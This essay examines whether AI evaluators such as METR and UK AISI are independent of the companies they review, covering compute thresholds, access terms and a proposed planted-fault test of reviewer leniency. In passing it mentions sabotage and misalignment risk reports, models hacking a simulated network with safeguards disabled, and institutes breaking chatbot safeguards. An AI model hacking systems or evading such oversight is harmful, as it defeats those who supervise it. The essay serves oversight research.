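Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time. Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments it learns from, then by six. A model with one trillion values trained on 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, just over the threshold, while the same model trained on two trillion fragments would need a tenth as many and fall well below it.

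RAND staff had given the White House drafts for this part of the order, so there is better evidence that particular people influenced the policy here than for most of the if-then commitments. But officials had other sources. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper Leung co-wrote, had discussed training computation in July 2023 as a way to decide which models to regulate, and the government already restricted chip exports based on the chips' performance. RAND's drafters may have supplied the idea, the number or only the legal wording.

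Laws elsewhere suggest that the idea needed few people to spread it once it was public. European legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023, a tenth of the American figure, so they seem to have decided for themselves where to set it. California used 10²⁶ in its 2025 law, SB 53. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but California's legislators could still have copied the number from it.

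Officials may still read a document without acting on it. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than universities, civil society groups and government bodies. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Someone who helps draft a rule therefore has a much better chance of changing it than someone who sends a good paper.

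### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR now reviews Anthropic, the first company to adopt its proposal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Christiano. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board only after the investigation ended, but this does not establish when talks about the seat began. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, though it acknowledges on its website that several have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use.

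In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for accountants would probably bar someone with such ties from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

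METR has been harsher in some reviews than in others, which counts against the idea that these ties made it lenient. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that the company generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate AI research, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote a second version of that review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

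The most important disagreement came in November, over the risk report Anthropic had issued in August. The public version said AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

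Anthropic's statement could be correct, since 1.97 is less than two, and still give readers the wrong impression. The wording mattered because Anthropic's if-then commitments include a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

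METR put Anthropic's current rate of progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so METR's and Anthropic's figures hardly differ given the uncertainty. They disagreed over how plainly to tell the public. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has close ties to both organisations, but Cotra's move from the funder to the evaluator evidently did not stop her from contradicting the company.

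Loyalty to Anthropic is a poor explanation for these findings, but a shared outlook is harder to rule out. People in AI safety have long worried that AI might speed up its own development, so an evaluator from that community would probably look hard for evidence of it. METR's finding contradicted Anthropic's report but strengthened the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had named the acceleration as his first concern in September and called on the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and if he is right, the evidence changed their minds.

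### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It considered the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the most serious category in the company's framework.

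Former OpenAI staff had helped to build the institute, which published a frightening result about an OpenAI model. This is not clear evidence of independence, because the institute was agreeing with the company and might not have spoken as plainly against OpenAI's wishes. It is also unclear which result would have favoured OpenAI. A report that a model hacks well may lead to restrictions, but it also advertises the model's power to customers who want it for defence.

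UK AISI's attacks on chatbot safeguards are better evidence, because no company benefits when the institute beats its safeguards in six hours. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so it has not spared the companies its staff came from. The public record doesn't show whether it tested each company's models equally hard.

### Access to models and permission to publish

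An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to avoid offending the company, wherever the evaluator's staff used to work. METR's work in the autumn of 2026 offers a rough way to separate the influence of access from that of career ties, because Anthropic changed the terms of access within weeks while METR's ties to the company stayed much the same.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR changed some wording and clarified points but kept its conclusions. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

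For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information.

This access seems to have made METR's judgements firmer. In September it had assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using ordinary programming access and some information from the company. METR (2026) concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, and probably could not fully automate AI research. It referred readers to the later assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information. METR's staff had the same friends and former employers both times, but could say more in the later assessment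 because they had seen more information. Even so, the weaker terms of the older arrangements had not stopped METR from criticising the February report.

The November terms left another problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR only as "an independent monitoring group", and most readers probably had to take its conclusions on trust. METR's social ties would matter much less if outsiders could check the data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let some people outside the field read it.

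Anthropic says that independent evaluators must not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions would rule out a shareholding like the one Ian Hogarth used to have, but not a shared office. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the companies, and that ordinary businesses are among the alternatives. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consultancy with few ties to AI safety. But Accenture helps business customers use Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

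Governments can also cut off access to models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

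UK AISI lost access even though Leung was still its chief technology officer and it had close working relationships with both companies. A request from the companies' own government outweighed those ties. The episode shows less about ordinary times, when no government intervenes and a company decides whom to trust with its model. The institute later regained access and had tested the two Astra models by December. Its report on them was blunt, even though the companies had just shown how easily they could shut it out.

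CAISI came under pressure from its own government, which by June 2026 had reportedly ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month on secret hacking tests let the responsible agencies decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and let the National Security Agency's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd argued in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that open findings help the whole field, citing CAISI's work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

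Past employment doesn't explain this halt, since CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had never worked for a frontier AI company and the reported orders came from above him. The DeepSeek evaluations fit the access explanation better. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no cooperation to lose by publishing the models' faults.

The halt also means that outsiders can't compare separate results from the two institutes. In late 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly ran the American institute, it and UK AISI published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. They ran those tests jointly, so neither institute's results can be used to check the other's.

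### Former colleagues on opposite sides of regulation

Anthropic's founders once worked alongside OpenAI's leaders, yet the two companies have often disagreed about regulation. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for AI licensing, which Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers guard against catastrophes. Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. The companies' shared history did not change, so it cannot explain why OpenAI asked for stricter rules in 2023 and opposed a strict bill a year later. Commercial interests, the details of each proposal and the leaders' own views are more likely causes.

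The 2026 elections made the split more visible. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted him to lose his June primary. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, staff and executives supported the same side.

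Employees of rival companies can share a political outlook even when the companies oppose each other. The donors may have had similar views before either company hired them, and people who give large sums to political campaigns are rarely typical of their colleagues. Still, the views common among a company's safety staff may be a better guide to what a former employee will do in government than the company's official position. A government official who used to work at OpenAI might well favour stricter rules than Brockman does.

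### How to test evaluators for leniency

The published reviews show that evaluators sometimes criticise companies to which they have close ties. They do not show whether evaluators without such ties would have been harsher, because nobody has given both groups the same evidence. A proper test would do so, and would distinguish the effects of skill from those of loyalty.

Researchers could take several companies' risk reports and plant faults in copies of them, such as a missing control experiment or a conclusion stronger than its data. They would assign the copies at random to two groups of reviewers, one made up of former Anthropic employees and the other of people with similar training who had never worked there. Both groups would know that some reports contained faults, but not which ones or how many. These are invented results:

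| Share of planted faults found | Anthropic's report | Other companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Former Anthropic staff | 70% | 80% |
| Reviewers who never worked there | 60% | 60% |

The former staff find more faults than outsiders do in every company's reports, which suggests skill. But their advantage is 20 points on other companies' reports and only 10 on Anthropic's, where their knowledge of the company should have helped them most. The 10-point difference is the estimate of their leniency. Replacing them with impartial outsiders would still make the review worse, because the former staff find more faults even in Anthropic's reports. Governments could improve the review by adding an outsider to the team.

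To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference like this, researchers would need about 670 chances to find a fault in each of the table's four cells. If every report contained 20 planted faults, that would mean at least 34 readings per cell, and more in practice, because careful readers tend to find many more faults than careless ones. That is far more than METR's handful of reviews, but a government or a large foundation could afford it.

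The reports would first have to be comparable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a possible starting point, because it covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. If every company answered the same questions in the same format, reviewers could compare them more fairly, and it would be easier to hide a company's name.

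Planted faults would test whether reviewers notice problems, but not whether they are willing to publish them when the company can withdraw its cooperation. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game a review. Evaluators could deposit their first findings with an outside body before the company saw them. Researchers could later compare those findings with the published versions to see whether evaluators had softened their criticism more for former employers or for companies whose next model they still needed to see.
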